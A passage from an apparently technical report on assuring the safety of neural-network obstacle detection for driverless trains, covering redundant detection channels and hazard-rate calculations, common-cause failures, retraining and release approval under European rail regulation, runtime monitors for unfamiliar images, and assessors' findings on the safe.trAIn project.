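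A map and the train's position provide another check on the detector. If the map shows a signal post 300 metres ahead and the detector cannot find it, either something is blocking the view or the train has the wrong position. In both cases, the train should not rely on a report that the track is free. Position also determines whether an obstacle is on the train's own track. In the shunting-yard simulations, a coarse map made the locomotive stop for obstacles on the neighbouring track. If the error instead placed an obstacle from the locomotive's track on the neighbouring one, the locomotive would ignore it.

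A second detector can find what the first one misses, especially if it uses a different kind of sensor. The locomotive in ProRail's *Automatic Shunting Oosterhout* (2023) had several cameras and a radar, with a driver always on board. A later Dutch trial used stereo cameras and lidar. According to Europe's Rail's *Results of automatically stabling* (2026), a passenger train made 49 GoA4 runs between Hengelo and Enschede in the summer of 2025, and operators in Utrecht could take over remotely. Even if none of the 49 runs had a dangerous failure, they would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 6% per run.

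### Two channels and a voter

Gleirscher and colleagues calculate the hazard rate for the design by Haxthausen and colleagues, which pairs conventional and learned detection. In each module, one channel has a camera and a conventional image-processing program, and the other has its own camera and a neural network. The voter, a further program, compares their answers:

| Conventional channel | Neural network | Voter's output |
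|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Obstacle | Obstacle, at the shorter of the two estimated distances |
| Obstacle | No obstacle | Obstacle |
| No obstacle | Obstacle | Obstacle |
| No obstacle | No obstacle | No obstacle |

If the channels keep disagreeing, the voter also reports a fault, and the train switches to a more restricted mode, such as remote control. Gleirscher and colleagues call this arrangement "two out of two" because both channels must agree before the train treats the track as clear.

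As long as the voter works, the module misses an obstacle only in the last row. But either channel can cause a false alarm, and the full design has six channels, so it can produce up to six times as many false alarms as a single channel. To stay within the German KOMPAS project's limit of 10⁻⁴ needless emergency brakings per hour, each channel could cause at most one every 60,000 hours.

Running the same network twice would be much less useful. Comparing two identical copies can reveal a calculation error in one computer, but both copies will miss the same people. Different networks are better, though Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, call it naive to think that two of them can simply confirm each other.

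### The five steps of the freight-train calculation

The calculation begins with a fault tree whose top event is the module reporting no obstacle when one is present. This can happen if the channels disagree and the voter handles the disagreement wrongly, or if both channels fail at once. Gleirscher and colleagues leave out ordinary design and programming errors because they require SIL 4 development for the hardware and software. The remaining causes are hardware faults and obstacles that the image recognition systematically misses.

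In the second step, the team looks for types of obstacle that a channel has never learned to detect. The team first sorts obstacle pictures into classes. For the network, two pictures belong to the same class if one can be gradually turned into the other without changing the network's output. For the conventional program, a class contains all pictures that make the program take the same path through its code.

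The team then needs to know how many random pictures it takes to see every class at least once. This is the coupon collector's problem, named after people who collect cards from packets and keep getting duplicates. If the classes make up shares p₁, p₂ and so on of all pictures, the expected number of samples is:

E = ∫₀^∞ [1 − (1 − e^(−p₁x)) × (1 − e^(−p₂x)) × …] dx

Here e^(−p₁x) is approximately the chance that the first class has not appeared after x pictures. The product is the chance that every class has appeared, and the expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one is still missing. Adding up this chance over all values of x gives the average number of pictures needed to see every class. Two equally common classes take 3 pictures on average. If one class makes up 90% of pictures and the other 10%, the average is about 10, because the team takes most of its pictures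 while waiting for the rare class.

To test for an overlooked class, the team adds an imaginary one whose obstacles the network always misses. With 20 equally common known classes, it takes an average of 72 pictures to see every class at least once. Adding an imaginary class that makes up 0.1% of pictures raises that average to about 1,003. The team tests enough pictures that such a class would very likely appear. If none does, Gleirscher and colleagues consider the list of classes complete at the chosen confidence level. If many pictures fit no known class, the team retrains the network and starts again.

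They prefer this method to counting misses, which takes too many pictures when misses are rare, but this method has the same problem. Ruling out a class with a share of 0.1% takes as many pictures as demonstrating a miss rate below 0.1% when no misses occur. The test also needs a large database of railway obstacles in realistic proportions. If the database contains no boulders, the team won't discover that the network misses them, however many pictures it draws.

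The third step tests whether the two channels reach their answers independently. For each picture, an algorithm identifies the pixels that determined each channel's answer. One channel might recognise a lorry by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille. A chi-squared test then checks whether the two pixel patterns are related. If they are, the team changes the network or its training data. If not, Gleirscher and colleagues multiply the two miss probabilities to get 4% × 4% = 0.16%.

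The fourth step adds other faults with a Markov model, which consists of states and the rates at which the system moves between them. In each cycle, both channels take a picture, interpret it and send the result to the voter, and any of these actions can fail. A program calculates how likely it is that a cycle with an obstacle ends in "no obstacle" without a fault warning. The answer is still 0.16%, because faults in the cameras and the voter are negligible compared with missed obstacles. One module therefore misses 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ obstacles per hour, about 1,300 times the target. (The original paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, which Peleska and colleagues corrected.)

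The last step combines three modules, each with a differently trained network and different image-processing software. A second voter brakes the train unless all three report a clear track:

2/24 × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ missed obstacles per hour

This is almost 300 times better than the target. Two modules would narrowly fail it, at 2.1 × 10⁻⁷. Peleska and colleagues suggest that, if the modules were better trained, the train could follow the majority of three to avoid needless stops. By the same calculation, each channel could then miss at most about 2.5% of obstacles.

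### Measured and assumed inputs

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles missed by each channel | 4% | Assumption, guided by published results for image recognition |
| Obstacles or degraded pictures | 2 in 24 hours | Assumption |
| Other fault probabilities | Much smaller | Estimates that railway experts found plausible |
| Independence of channels and modules | Complete | Assumption, with a proposed test but no test results |
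| Maximum speed | 120 km/h | Limit of the published evidence on camera-based detection |

None of these figures was measured on the modelled train, which nobody has built. Although the formula does not include speed, the result does not apply to a regional train travelling at 140 km/h.

One obstacle every 12 hours seems cautious. The Serbian drivers' recollections suggested roughly one event in 2,500 hours, which would make the calculated rate about 200 times lower. The two figures are not fully comparable, though, because the freight-train figure includes degraded pictures, such as those taken in fog.

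The calculation also assumes only one detection attempt per obstacle, although the model assumes ten cycles a second. This is cautious if a later picture corrects a miss in time. But the calculation counts a detection as a success even if the train is already too close to stop.

Gleirscher and colleagues point out that EN 50129 permits redundancy arguments only for random hardware faults, so it does not accept the calculation as it stands. Two computers seldom break at the same moment, but a weakness in a trained network is always present, and a second network may share it. The researchers therefore rely on UL 4600, which allows for systematic failures that remain after training.

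### Classification clusters and handwritten digits

The extended version by Peleska and colleagues gives a method for finding the classes for the second step. A classification cluster contains all pictures that receive the same answer from the network. The method divides each cluster into smaller classes by drawing straight lines between pictures, treating each picture as a point whose coordinates are its pixel values. If the network's answer stays the same along the line and is either always correct or always wrong there, the two pictures belong to the same class. Otherwise, the algorithm tries other known classes and creates a new one if none fits.

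Peleska and colleagues also rely less on the coupon collector's formula. They find it easier to simulate random samples and see how probable an undetected class could be. To be conservative, they add this probability to the miss rate for the known classes.

Peleska and colleagues tested the search for classes on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small pictures of handwritten digits. The digits 0, 1 and 2 stood for three types of obstacle, and 3 to 9 for a clear track. Apart from a few misclassified pictures, the algorithm sorted the 60,000 training pictures into five classes. On the 10,000 test pictures, the network mistook 52 obstacles for a clear track. The researchers report this as an error rate of 0.52%, but only about 3,000 of the test pictures showed an obstacle, so the network missed about 1.7% of obstacles.

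An experiment with MNIST digits cannot support the conclusion of Peleska and colleagues that the network is suitable for a freight train's detection system. It does show that the search for classes works on a small network, although the largest cluster took more than three hours. An MNIST picture has 784 values, while a high-definition colour picture has about 6.2 million. The researchers expect the method to work on colour pictures of real obstacles but had not tried it, partly because they knew of no public image database for railway obstacles.

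### Common causes

The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the argument. If two channels each miss 1% of obstacles and their misses are independent, both will miss an obstacle once in 10,000 encounters. If a tenth of each channel's misses instead come from a cause that makes both fail, they will fail together in 0.1% of encounters from that cause and in another 0.008% by coincidence (0.9% × 0.9%), or about once in 925 encounters overall.

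The freight-train result is even more sensitive because it multiplies six miss probabilities. The following table keeps all the other assumptions but lets some of a module's misses affect all three modules:

| Share of a module's misses that affect all three | Missed obstacles per hour |
|---|---|
| None | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 100 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
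| 1 in 10 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

The system meets the target only if at most about one in 1,300 of a module's misses also affects the other two. If the train met only one obstacle in 2,500 hours, the limit would be about one in six. Measuring how often obstacles occur may therefore be an easier way to strengthen the argument than making the channels more independent.

Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge fog, snow and sandstorms as common causes, but expect the system to detect them. In dense fog, successive pictures look identical and show no shapes, while snow produces something like random noise. At least one channel should then report a fault, and the train makes an emergency stop. This is plausible for fog that hides everything, but in lighter fog a camera may show the first 150 metres of track clearly and not show a person 300 metres away. Neither warning sign appears in that case.

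Darkness is probably a more important cause than their examples because it comes every night. All six cameras depend on the same headlights, and a person in a dark coat is hard to see in every picture. Suppose each channel misses 2% of obstacles by day and 22% at night, and one encounter in ten happens at night. The average is still 4%. Even if the channels are completely independent within each period, the system now misses 9.4 × 10⁻⁷ obstacles per hour, about nine times the target, and almost all of these misses happen at night. A team should therefore do the multiplication separately for each micro-ODD and then take a weighted average of the results.

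Networks can also share gaps in their training. If three networks learn from a data set that doesn't label fallen trees, none of them will learn to recognise one, even if their structures differ. Zeller and Schnitzer could not show that the difference between synthetic and real data was under control, so networks trained on the same artificial pictures of rain might also all fail in real rain. The conventional channels avoid this problem only if their developers did not tune them on the same pictures as the networks.

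Using different types of sensor removes some of these common causes. A lidar provides its own light, so it does not depend on the headlights, and radar works better in fog than cameras or lidar. Putting sensors in different places also helps. The European SMART2 project combined detection on the train with two subsystems along the track. The combined system detected obstacles well over two kilometres away on a Serbian test line, according to *Improving autonomous object detection systems for trains*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research information service. In fog, a camera at a level crossing could detect a person 20 metres from it before any sensor on the approaching train could.

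### Can independence be tested?

Gleirscher and colleagues answer these objections with the test of decisive pixels in the third step. It is a reasonable way to find two networks that rely on the same detail, such as orange vests. But it does not measure whether the channels miss the same obstacles, which can happen even when they rely on different details. One channel might recognise people by their heads and the other by their legs, and darkness can hide both.

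The test could also reject a good pair of channels. Two detectors that work properly should both rely on pixels that show the obstacle, so their patterns will usually be related. And if the chi-squared test finds no relationship, the sample may have been too small to reveal one.

Counting joint misses is more direct. For the two channels that each miss 1% of encounters, a test of 10,000 encounters should produce about one joint miss if their misses are independent, and about 11 if a tenth of the misses have a common cause. A team could detect that difference, at least in simulation. Adding channels can make the train safer, but confirming the whole system's rate directly, without assuming independence, would still take about 2.5 million encounters without a miss, as many as for a single detector.

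### The SAFEXPLAIN railway case

The European research project SAFEXPLAIN, which ended in September 2025, developed a different safety pattern. Its railway case, led by the Spanish research centre IKERLAN, concerns fully autonomous trains. AI-on-Demand Platform's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023) describes a plan in which neural networks locate people and obstacles on the track and near the doors, and perform the safety function together with conventional safety software.

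SAFEXPLAIN adds checks on whether the train should trust a particular answer. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* describes three:

- Does the picture differ from the training data, for example because a dog appears in front of a network trained only on people?
- Can the model give a reliable answer even though the picture resembles its training data?
- Does the picture contain enough information, or do objects overlap too much?

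The SAFEXPLAIN project demonstrated the general pattern in July 2025 with a small system for docking spacecraft. According to insideHPC's *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025), the AI influences decisions but does not make them alone, and other components monitor the system for drift and sensor faults.

The freight-train design depends mainly on disagreement between channels, so it cannot detect a miss that all of them share. SAFEXPLAIN's checks might detect one if its cause makes the picture look unfamiliar or unclear. That would help in light fog or with a fallen tree, but it requires a runtime monitor that reliably recognises such pictures, which safe.trAIn lacked. If the monitor fails on the same pictures as the network, the common cause remains.

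*Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (2025), by the partner exida Development, includes test scenarios for the railway case. Another partner, the space company AIKO, reports that the consortium validated its guidelines and tools in all three case studies. However, the partners do not seem to have published a miss rate or a hazard rate for the railway case. IKERLAN planned to simulate the algorithms' inputs and outputs to avoid buying expensive equipment, but such a simulation cannot measure how often real sensors fail together.

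## Keeping the safety case valid when the model or the railway changes

When engineers change approved software under EN 50716, they repeat the tests for the functions that the change affects. After they retrain a network, they cannot tell which functions are affected.

A learned component also needs changes more often than ordinary software. Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance*, expect developers to update the model throughout the train's life, because no data set covers every unusual situation. They give three reasons for an update: anomalies in operation, a changed environment, and new legal requirements such as additional mandatory tests. But railways usually update safety-critical software only after several months or years, because reassessment takes a long time.

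How a change weakens the safety case depends on its source. The operating environment can change while the model stays fixed, developers can retrain the model between releases, or the model can learn while the train is running.

### A frozen model on a changing line

A frozen model always gives the same output for the same input, so its test results stay correct, but they may no longer reflect how it performs on the line. Suppose a detector misses 4% of people in one style of dark coat and 0.5% of everyone else. If 5% of people wear the coat, the overall miss rate is about 0.7%, which meets a 1% target. If the coat becomes fashionable and 30% of people wear it, the miss rate rises to 1.55% with no change to the software.

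The operator would hardly notice the effect of this change in fashion by counting misses. A fleet of 50 trains, each running 4,000 hours a year and meeting one dangerous obstacle per 10,000 train-hours, encounters 20 obstacles a year. The change would raise expected misses from about one every seven years to about one every three. To detect the drift sooner, the operator has to monitor something more common, such as the clothes of people waiting on platforms.

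The train can also change. In their review of methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) list blurred camera images and worn sensor mountings that vibrate more than before.

### Retraining between releases

After retraining, the hazard log, the description of the line and the labelling guideline usually remain valid. The measurements of the old model's behaviour do not apply to the new one, so the team has to repeat them.

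The team does not have to stage every encounter again when the detector changes. The new version can process the raw sensor data from earlier tests, because the detector does not affect what the cameras record before the train brakes. But developers study the cases that the old version missed and look for similar training data, so the test set becomes a little less independent with each release. Walter and Hegemann warn of such data leakage, in which knowledge of the test set reaches the training set and makes the model look better than it is. The team therefore needs to keep some recordings away from the developers and add new ones for each release.

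### Learning in service

If the model learned in service, the copy on each of the 50 trains would learn from different data, so the operator would end up with 50 different detectors, none of which the team had tested.

A team could try to justify the learning procedure instead of each version of the model. It would have to prove that nothing the train might encounter could push the miss rate above 1%. The proof would have to cover every set of parameters the model could reach, and existing proof methods already struggle with a single large network.

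Rail has no accepted way to approve a model that adjusts itself during operation. Under the standards and Regulation 402/2013, someone defines a change, evaluates it and decides whether to put it into service, but nobody makes that decision when the model changes itself.

Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) reach a similar view about aircraft in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*. They note that learning in operation can invalidate an accepted safety case. They would update the written argument between missions, at well-defined points, because its main purpose is to convince people. On a railway, trains could keep running the approved version while collecting data every day for developers to use in the next release.

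### The safe.trAIn release process

The safe.trAIn project adapted MLOps, a practice from internet companies in which developers release new versions of a model frequently and use data from operation to improve it. Suppose the regional train's detector performed badly in heavy snow during its first winter. A new release would go through the following steps:

1. **Data:** The team selects recordings from the winter, looks for unusual cases, adds synthetic pictures where necessary and checks the labels. If the operational design domain (ODD) did not describe such snow, the team corrects it and repeats the hazard analysis.
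2. **Training:** Developers train the model and measure its performance on separate data. If it misses a requirement, they change the data or the design and try again.
3. **Automatic production of evidence:** Software runs the prepared checks on the data and the model and stores the results with the exact version they belong to. The team then combines the model with the conventional software and tests both, first in simulation and then on the train's own hardware.
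4. **Shadow running:** The new version runs on a train without controlling it. If the results are good, it controls the brakes in further tests on a test track.
5. **Update of the safety case:** The argument is a computer model in Goal Structuring Notation, so the team can attach each new result to the claim it supports.
6. **Independent assessment:** Assessors review the updated safety case before the release goes into operation.
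7. **Monitoring:** The trains look for new situations and possible unsafe behaviour, and the data go into the next release.

Zeller and Schnitzer report that software can also generate part of the documentation for the reviews, which people still have to carry out.

Much of the process is still only planned. Zeller and colleagues leave open how to adapt the safety case automatically when the ODD or the data change, and how assessors could reuse results from an earlier release. If assessors have to start over with each release, faster training and testing will save little time, since reassessment is what makes railway updates slow today.

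Shadow running is much better at revealing false alarms than misses. To support a limit of 10⁻⁴ needless emergency brakings per hour with 95% confidence, the new version must run for about 30,000 hours without one. The fleet of 50 trains accumulates these hours in 55 days, but at 20 obstacles a year, it would take about 15 years to collect 300 encounters. The old and new versions can run side by side so that people only have to examine the pictures for which their outputs differ, but this will not reveal anyone whom both versions miss.

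### The significance test for a retrained detector

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) contains a test for whether a change is significant. If a country has its own official rule, that rule applies. Otherwise, the company first asks whether the change affects safety at all. If it does, the company uses expert judgement and six criteria to decide whether the change is significant:

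| Criterion | Retrained person detector |
|---|---|
| Failure consequence: the credible worst case, allowing for barriers outside the system | The train misses a person and kills them, unless something else triggers the brakes in time |
| Novelty for the railway sector and for the company | High at first, lower after several releases by the same process |
| Complexity of the change | The developers added some recordings, but nobody can say what each changed parameter does |
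| Monitoring: inability to observe the change in service and intervene | A miss may leave no trace unless another sensor or a person notices it |
| Reversibility: inability to return to the earlier system | Low concern, because the operator can reload the old parameters if the hardware is the same |
| Additionality: earlier changes that the company did not consider significant | All recent retraining counts as well |

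A significant change requires the full risk management process and an independent assessment. For any other change, the company only has to document the reasons for its decision.

The regulation does not state how to weigh the criteria, so two companies could reach different conclusions about the same release. For a train without a driver, calling a retrained detector an insignificant change would be hard to justify, because the worst case is a death and a miss is difficult to observe. Reloading the old version can limit how long a bad release stays in service, but only if somebody notices the problem. The assessors of the Stuttgart S-Bahn vehicle could reach a different conclusion because a driver remained responsible for watching the track.

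The result also depends on where the company draws the boundary of the system. An independent lidar counts as an outside barrier, and makes the worst case look milder, if the company assesses only the camera network, but not if it assesses the whole detection system. The additionality criterion closes another loophole by preventing a company from splitting one large change into ten small ones and ignoring their combined effect.

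Regular releases could still be practical under this regulation. The assessment body does not have to examine a company's processes for managing safety and quality if a suitable body has already certified them. A company could therefore have its retraining process certified once. For each release, the assessors would check that the team had followed the process and that the results were good enough.

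### A release that improves the average

Suppose the team has divided the ODD into 40 micro-ODDs and requires 299 encounters without a miss in each, the number that supports a 1% limit with 95% confidence. That makes 11,960 encounters for every release. Version 1 failed only in heavy snow, so the operator put a driver on board whenever it snowed heavily. The developers then added many winter recordings and trained version 2, with these invented results:

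| Micro-ODD | Misses by version 1 | Misses by version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person in heavy snow | 30 of 299 | 0 of 299 |
| Person crouching at dusk | 0 of 299 | 6 of 299 |
| The other 38 together | 0 of 11,362 | 0 of 11,362 |
| All 40 | 30 of 11,960 (0.25%) | 6 of 11,960 (0.05%) |

The new version misses a fifth as many people overall, but it fails the requirement for people crouching at dusk, perhaps because nearly everyone in the winter recordings was standing. If the team had tested only in snow because it meant to change only how the detector performs there, it would have released a detector that misses 2% of crouching people.

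The operator could keep version 1, or use version 2 and put a driver on board at dusk. It could also install both and switch to version 2 when it snows, but the function that recognises heavy snow would then affect safety and need its own evidence. Training a third version might solve both problems, but would mean repeating all 40 tests.

Staging 11,960 encounters at 20 a day takes 598 days, so a correction for one winter would arrive after the next winter. Replaying recordings takes much less time, provided that enough of them are still independent and the sensors have not changed.

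Requiring zero misses also becomes unreasonable across so many tests. A detector that misses 1 person in 1,000 in every micro-ODD has a tenth of the target miss rate, but it would pass all 40 tests only about once in 160,000 attempts. If the team instead allows up to five misses in 1,049 encounters, the same detector passes all 40 about 97% of the time, but the total rises to 41,960 encounters per release. A team that plans frequent releases should therefore keep the number of micro-ODDs small and build a large library of recordings early.

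### Recognising unfamiliar pictures

Release tests cannot cover what the line will look like a year later, so a runtime monitor checks during operation whether the learned component is still within the conditions the team assured it for. One common type, the out-of-distribution detector, flags inputs unlike the training data.

Such a detector can measure how far a new picture lies from the training pictures, for instance by comparing the values that a network calculates for each. Another method is to train a second network to compress and reconstruct pictures. It learns to do this well for familiar scenes, so a poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar one. The monitor can be part of the detection model, which saves computing time, or a separate program, which makes it more independent of that model.

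Hodge and colleagues distinguish several kinds of situation that a model may not handle reliably. A flooded track might lie outside the ODD. Dense fog might be within the ODD but hardly appear in the training data. The model might also have learned a situation badly even though the training data included it, as with the crouching people in version 2. A monitor that only compares pictures with the training data is unlikely to raise an alarm in that last case.

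According to the review, these detectors can support a safety case at several stages. During data collection, they can provide evidence that the recordings cover the ODD and contain nothing irrelevant to it. During training and verification, they can show where the model has not learned enough, and their results can be part of the release criteria. In operation, they can support the claim that current conditions still match the assumptions in the safety case. To do this, they must recognise both sudden changes, such as a lighting failure, and slow ones, such as plant growth.

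Monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs cannot support the claim that a familiar-looking picture is safe. Hodge and colleagues criticise studies that treat "unfamiliar" and "unsafe" as the same thing. In their example, a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings should work normally under a black ceiling, but a monitor may raise an alarm at the irrelevant change in colour. SMIRK's anomaly detector made a more dangerous mistake of this kind when it rejected construction workers.

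Inputs that closely resemble the training data but mean something different are especially difficult. A train might, for example, encounter a person under a grey tarpaulin who looks like a pile of ballast. Hodge and colleagues also found that few papers report a detector's computation time, and even fewer report its maximum, which a braking system needs. Some popular methods train several networks and treat disagreement between them as uncertainty. Hodge and colleagues consider these estimates inadequate for most safety-critical uses during operation, but suitable for verification and for systems with low safety integrity levels.

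The safety case needs a measurable requirement for the monitor that detects unfamiliar scenes, such as the share of those scenes it must recognise at a given rate of false alarms. Each release must also include tests of the monitor, because new training data change what counts as familiar.

### What the train should do on an alarm

Zeller and colleagues suggest that a train could handle a new situation by, for example, switching to a safe state. This usually means stopping, but an emergency stop after every alarm would be impractical. At ten pictures a second, a monitor that wrongly flags 1 picture in 1,000 raises 36 false alarms an hour. Stopping can also create new dangers, for example if the train is in a tunnel or passengers climb out onto the track.

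Hodge and colleagues mention two other responses, calling a human operator and continuing with reduced performance. A graded response for the regional train could combine them:

- **A single unfamiliar picture:** The train ignores any report from the camera network that the track is clear, and relies on the lidar and the next pictures.
- **Unfamiliar pictures for a second or more:** The train slows down until it can stop within the distance that its other sensors cover reliably.
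- **A lasting alarm:** The train continues slowly to the next station if the other sensors work, and a control centre decides what happens next. If they do not work, it stops.

The safety case has to justify each delay. At 120 km/h, the train travels 33 metres while it waits one second for confirmation. If the lidar's range is down to 100 metres, the train may be going too fast to stop for a person the cameras have missed. The monitor therefore has to raise its alarm before visibility becomes that poor, or the train needs a lower speed limit from the start.

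Asaadi and colleagues tested a similar choice between continuing, slowing down and stopping on an uncrewed aircraft that taxis by camera. A neural network estimates how far the aircraft is from the runway's centreline. A second model combines these estimates with the camera image, earlier positions and a check for unfamiliar images. It calculates the probability that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the line, both now and about two seconds ahead. If the probability of being outside this limit reaches 30%, the claim that the aircraft is taxiing safely no longer holds.

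The researchers tried this in a flight simulator with a network trained only in clear weather. Under an overcast midday sky, the network's own estimates revealed only 1% of the cases where the aircraft was too far from the line, while the second model detected 99%. However, the second model also raised a false alarm in 20% of the cases where the aircraft was within the limit, which on a train would cause a lot of needless braking. Its task was also easier than it would be on a railway. An aircraft's position changes gradually, so earlier positions help to predict the next one, but a train's past observations reveal little about a person who has just stepped out from behind a pillar.

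### Dynamic assurance cases and safety performance indicators

A monitor can react within seconds, but the company also needs to know over months whether the claims in its safety case still hold. A dynamic assurance case links those claims to measurements from operation. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) does this with safety performance indicators. Each consists of a metric, a threshold and an exposure, which is the period or number of events over which the company measures the metric. For example, an indicator could require that in 1,000 encounters where platform cameras see a person near the platform edge, the train fails to report the person at most twice. If the count reaches 3, the team has to investigate the claim that depends on this indicator.

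Denney and Pai are particularly concerned with practical drift, in which people gradually relax safety measures to improve performance. A railway might raise its dusk speed limit from 45 to 50 km/h to keep to the timetable, then delay braking slightly to avoid needless stops. Both changes seem harmless as long as no accident follows. Drift in the surroundings is a separate problem, but the same measurements can reveal it. If a new school doubles the number of people who cross the line, the detector will miss twice as many people per hour even if it works as well as before.

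Their worked example again concerns a taxiing aircraft, with illustrative numbers. If the centreline markings are hard to see, the aircraft should stop relying on its neural network and switch to another method. This failover worked in 24 of 32 tests before the system entered service, or 75%. To use the runway more efficiently, the operator then lets the aircraft drift further before it switches. In ten taxi runs, the failover violates its original requirement four times. Denney and Pai add the new results to the old ones, which gives 30 successes in 42 attempts:

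| Quantity | Before service | After ten taxi runs |
|---|---|---|
| Failover works | 75% | 71% |
| Markings are obscured | 5% | 6.7% |
| Aircraft leaves the side of the runway | 1.60 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.39 × 10⁻⁵ |

The risk is now 1.49 times its previous level but is still in the same broad risk category, so an assessor who looked only at the category would miss the increase. If the operator also delays emergency braking, the risk rises to about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, 15 times the original value. That exceeds the approved level, even if no aircraft has yet left the runway.

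The example also shows how easily such figures can mislead. Denney and Pai set the threshold at two failures in ten runs. A failover that still worked 75% of the time would exceed this threshold in 47% of all sets of ten runs, and people would soon ignore an indicator with so many false alarms. The calculation also counts all ten runs as tests of the failover, but assumes that the markings were obscured in only four of them. If the aircraft needed the failover four times and the failover failed each time, the risk ratio would be about 1.7 instead of 1.49. A railway likewise has to count encounters with obstacles rather than journeys, since a journey without an obstacle does not test whether the train detects one.

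For a driverless train, these indicators seem most useful for common events, such as people near platforms, false alarms and disagreements between sensors. Collisions and failures to detect people on the open track are too rare to reveal a change soon enough. Relying on common events assumes that they are linked to the rare ones, so the safety case has to explain why a detector that works on platforms should also work elsewhere.

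### Concept drift, new clothing and new objects

The safe.trAIn project set concept drift aside on the grounds that people will not evolve during the lifetime of a train. The strength of that argument depends on which kinds of change count as concept drift, and Hodge and colleagues give definitions that help to distinguish them.

New clothing is a covariate shift, meaning that the images change but the correct labels do not, since a person in an unfamiliar coat is still a person. The project's reason for excluding concept drift therefore holds here, but the miss rate can still rise above the target, as it did with the dark coat in the earlier example, without any change in human anatomy. The safety case has to address new clothing under data drift, which the project left unresolved.

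A new kind of object can require a new label, which Hodge and colleagues call a label shift. For example, shared electric scooters were almost unknown in European cities before 2018 but became common within a few years, so a train that entered service in 2015 would have encountered them early in its life. Its detector might well recognise a rider as a person, but perhaps not a scooter lying across the rails. A rider also approaches a level crossing at 20 km/h without moving their legs, which could cause errors in software designed on the assumption that people walk. A conventional lidar program that responds to anything in the train's path would help.

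In a true concept shift, the correct answer for the same picture changes. For example, if the detector has learned to report anyone within 50 centimetres of the platform edge and the railway increases the distance to 1 metre, the correct answer for somebody standing 80 centimetres away changes from "safe" to "report". New legislation, which Zeller and colleagues list among the reasons for retraining, could have the same effect.

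The project was therefore too quick to exclude concept drift altogether, though it was right that human evolution is no threat to the detector. A change in the rules is easier to manage than a change in fashion because the railway company knows about it in advance. No runtime monitor could detect a rule change from the pictures, but the company can require anyone who changes a rule about people or obstacles to inform the team responsible for the detector. Before the new rule takes effect, the team has to correct the affected labels, retrain the model if necessary and repeat the tests against the new definition.

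## Assessing a finished safety case

Once the team has finished its argument, outside assessors have to decide whether to believe it. For conventional software, they spend much of their time checking the development process against a list of approved techniques. No such list exists for a trained model, so the assessors of the regional train have to judge the argument itself.

### Who decides what

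Several bodies share the decision in European rail:

| Who | What they examine | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Independent safety assessor | The system and its software, against EN 50129 and EN 50716 | Whether the evidence supports the claimed safety integrity level |
| Assessment body | The company's risk management, against Regulation 402/2013 | Whether the company applied the process correctly and the results are suitable |
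| Notified body | The train, against the European technical specifications | Whether it conforms to them |
| The company proposing the change | The assessment body's report | Whether to accept the change as safe |
| Authorising authority | The complete application | Whether the train may enter the market |

The European Union Agency for Railways authorises trains that will run in several countries. For a train that will run in only one country, the applicant can choose the national authority instead, which in Germany is the Eisenbahn-Bundesamt.

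The independent safety assessor and the assessment body are easy to confuse, but Jovicic (2022) stresses in *Explanatory Note on the CSM Assessment Body* that one cannot stand in for the other. The independent safety assessor exists only in the standards, which do not require any authority to confirm the assessor's competence. An assessment body normally needs accreditation or official recognition. It may belong to the company whose train it assesses, as long as it has no part in the design, risk assessment, operation or maintenance of that train. Jovicic defends this arrangement by arguing that some railway fields have very few experts, so competence can matter more than complete separation. Machine learning for train control is surely one of those fields.

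The assessment body has limited power. It may report that a threshold has no basis, but it may not propose a better one, because it would then be judging its own advice. It also has no say in whether a change, such as a retrained detector, is significant enough to need its assessment. Its conclusions do not bind the company, which can disagree as long as it documents why. The company then signs a declaration that it has reduced all identified risks to an acceptable level.

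Once an assessment body has reported and the company has accepted the change, other authorities must recognise the result. They may ask for further checks only if they can demonstrate a substantial safety risk. Recognition applies where the system's functions, operation and surroundings are the same and the risk criteria are equivalent. Otherwise, the new assessment concentrates on the differences. This works well for a relay, but nobody can say in advance which differences between two lines matter to a neural network. A detector accepted for a line through flat farmland might fail on another line because it has tunnels or a different colour of ballast.

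Assessors also disagree about how thoroughly they should examine a safety case. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Recommendation for Use 01* describes two views. In the first, the assessment body takes samples and follows individual issues vertically through the documents until it can form an expert judgement. In the second, it only checks that the company carried out the steps. The second view is untenable for a learned component, because SMIRK's developers carried out every step of AMLAS and their anomaly detector still rejected construction workers.

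### What TÜV Rheinland found

The safe.trAIn project gave assessors a chance to practise. TÜV Rheinland examined the project's example safety case, and Röhrig (2025), in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, reports the results:

| Subject | Finding |
|---|---|
| Rules for the vehicle as a whole | Regulation 402/2013, EN 50126 and EN 50129 still apply, even with learned components |
| Acceptance criteria and thresholds | The reasons for choosing them were not yet convincing |
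| Heatmaps, which colour the parts of a picture that influenced the network | Their meaning depends heavily on who interprets them |
| Tests | Their number, representativeness and statistical significance were not yet convincing |
| Software tools for training and testing | The project did not examine whether they were suitable |
| Dissimilar detection paths | The project considered them but did not implement them |
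| Combination of the components | It is unclear whether they perform better together than separately |
| Detection performance | Not sufficient for the intended use |
| Overall method | Promising, but the project would have to apply it more fully and precisely |

TÜV NORD Systems' *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* summarises a parallel assessment and reports that the detection system did not reach its required range of 600 metres. A train travelling at about 106 km/h could stop within that distance, assuming a reaction time of 2 seconds and a deceleration of 0.8 metres per second squared.

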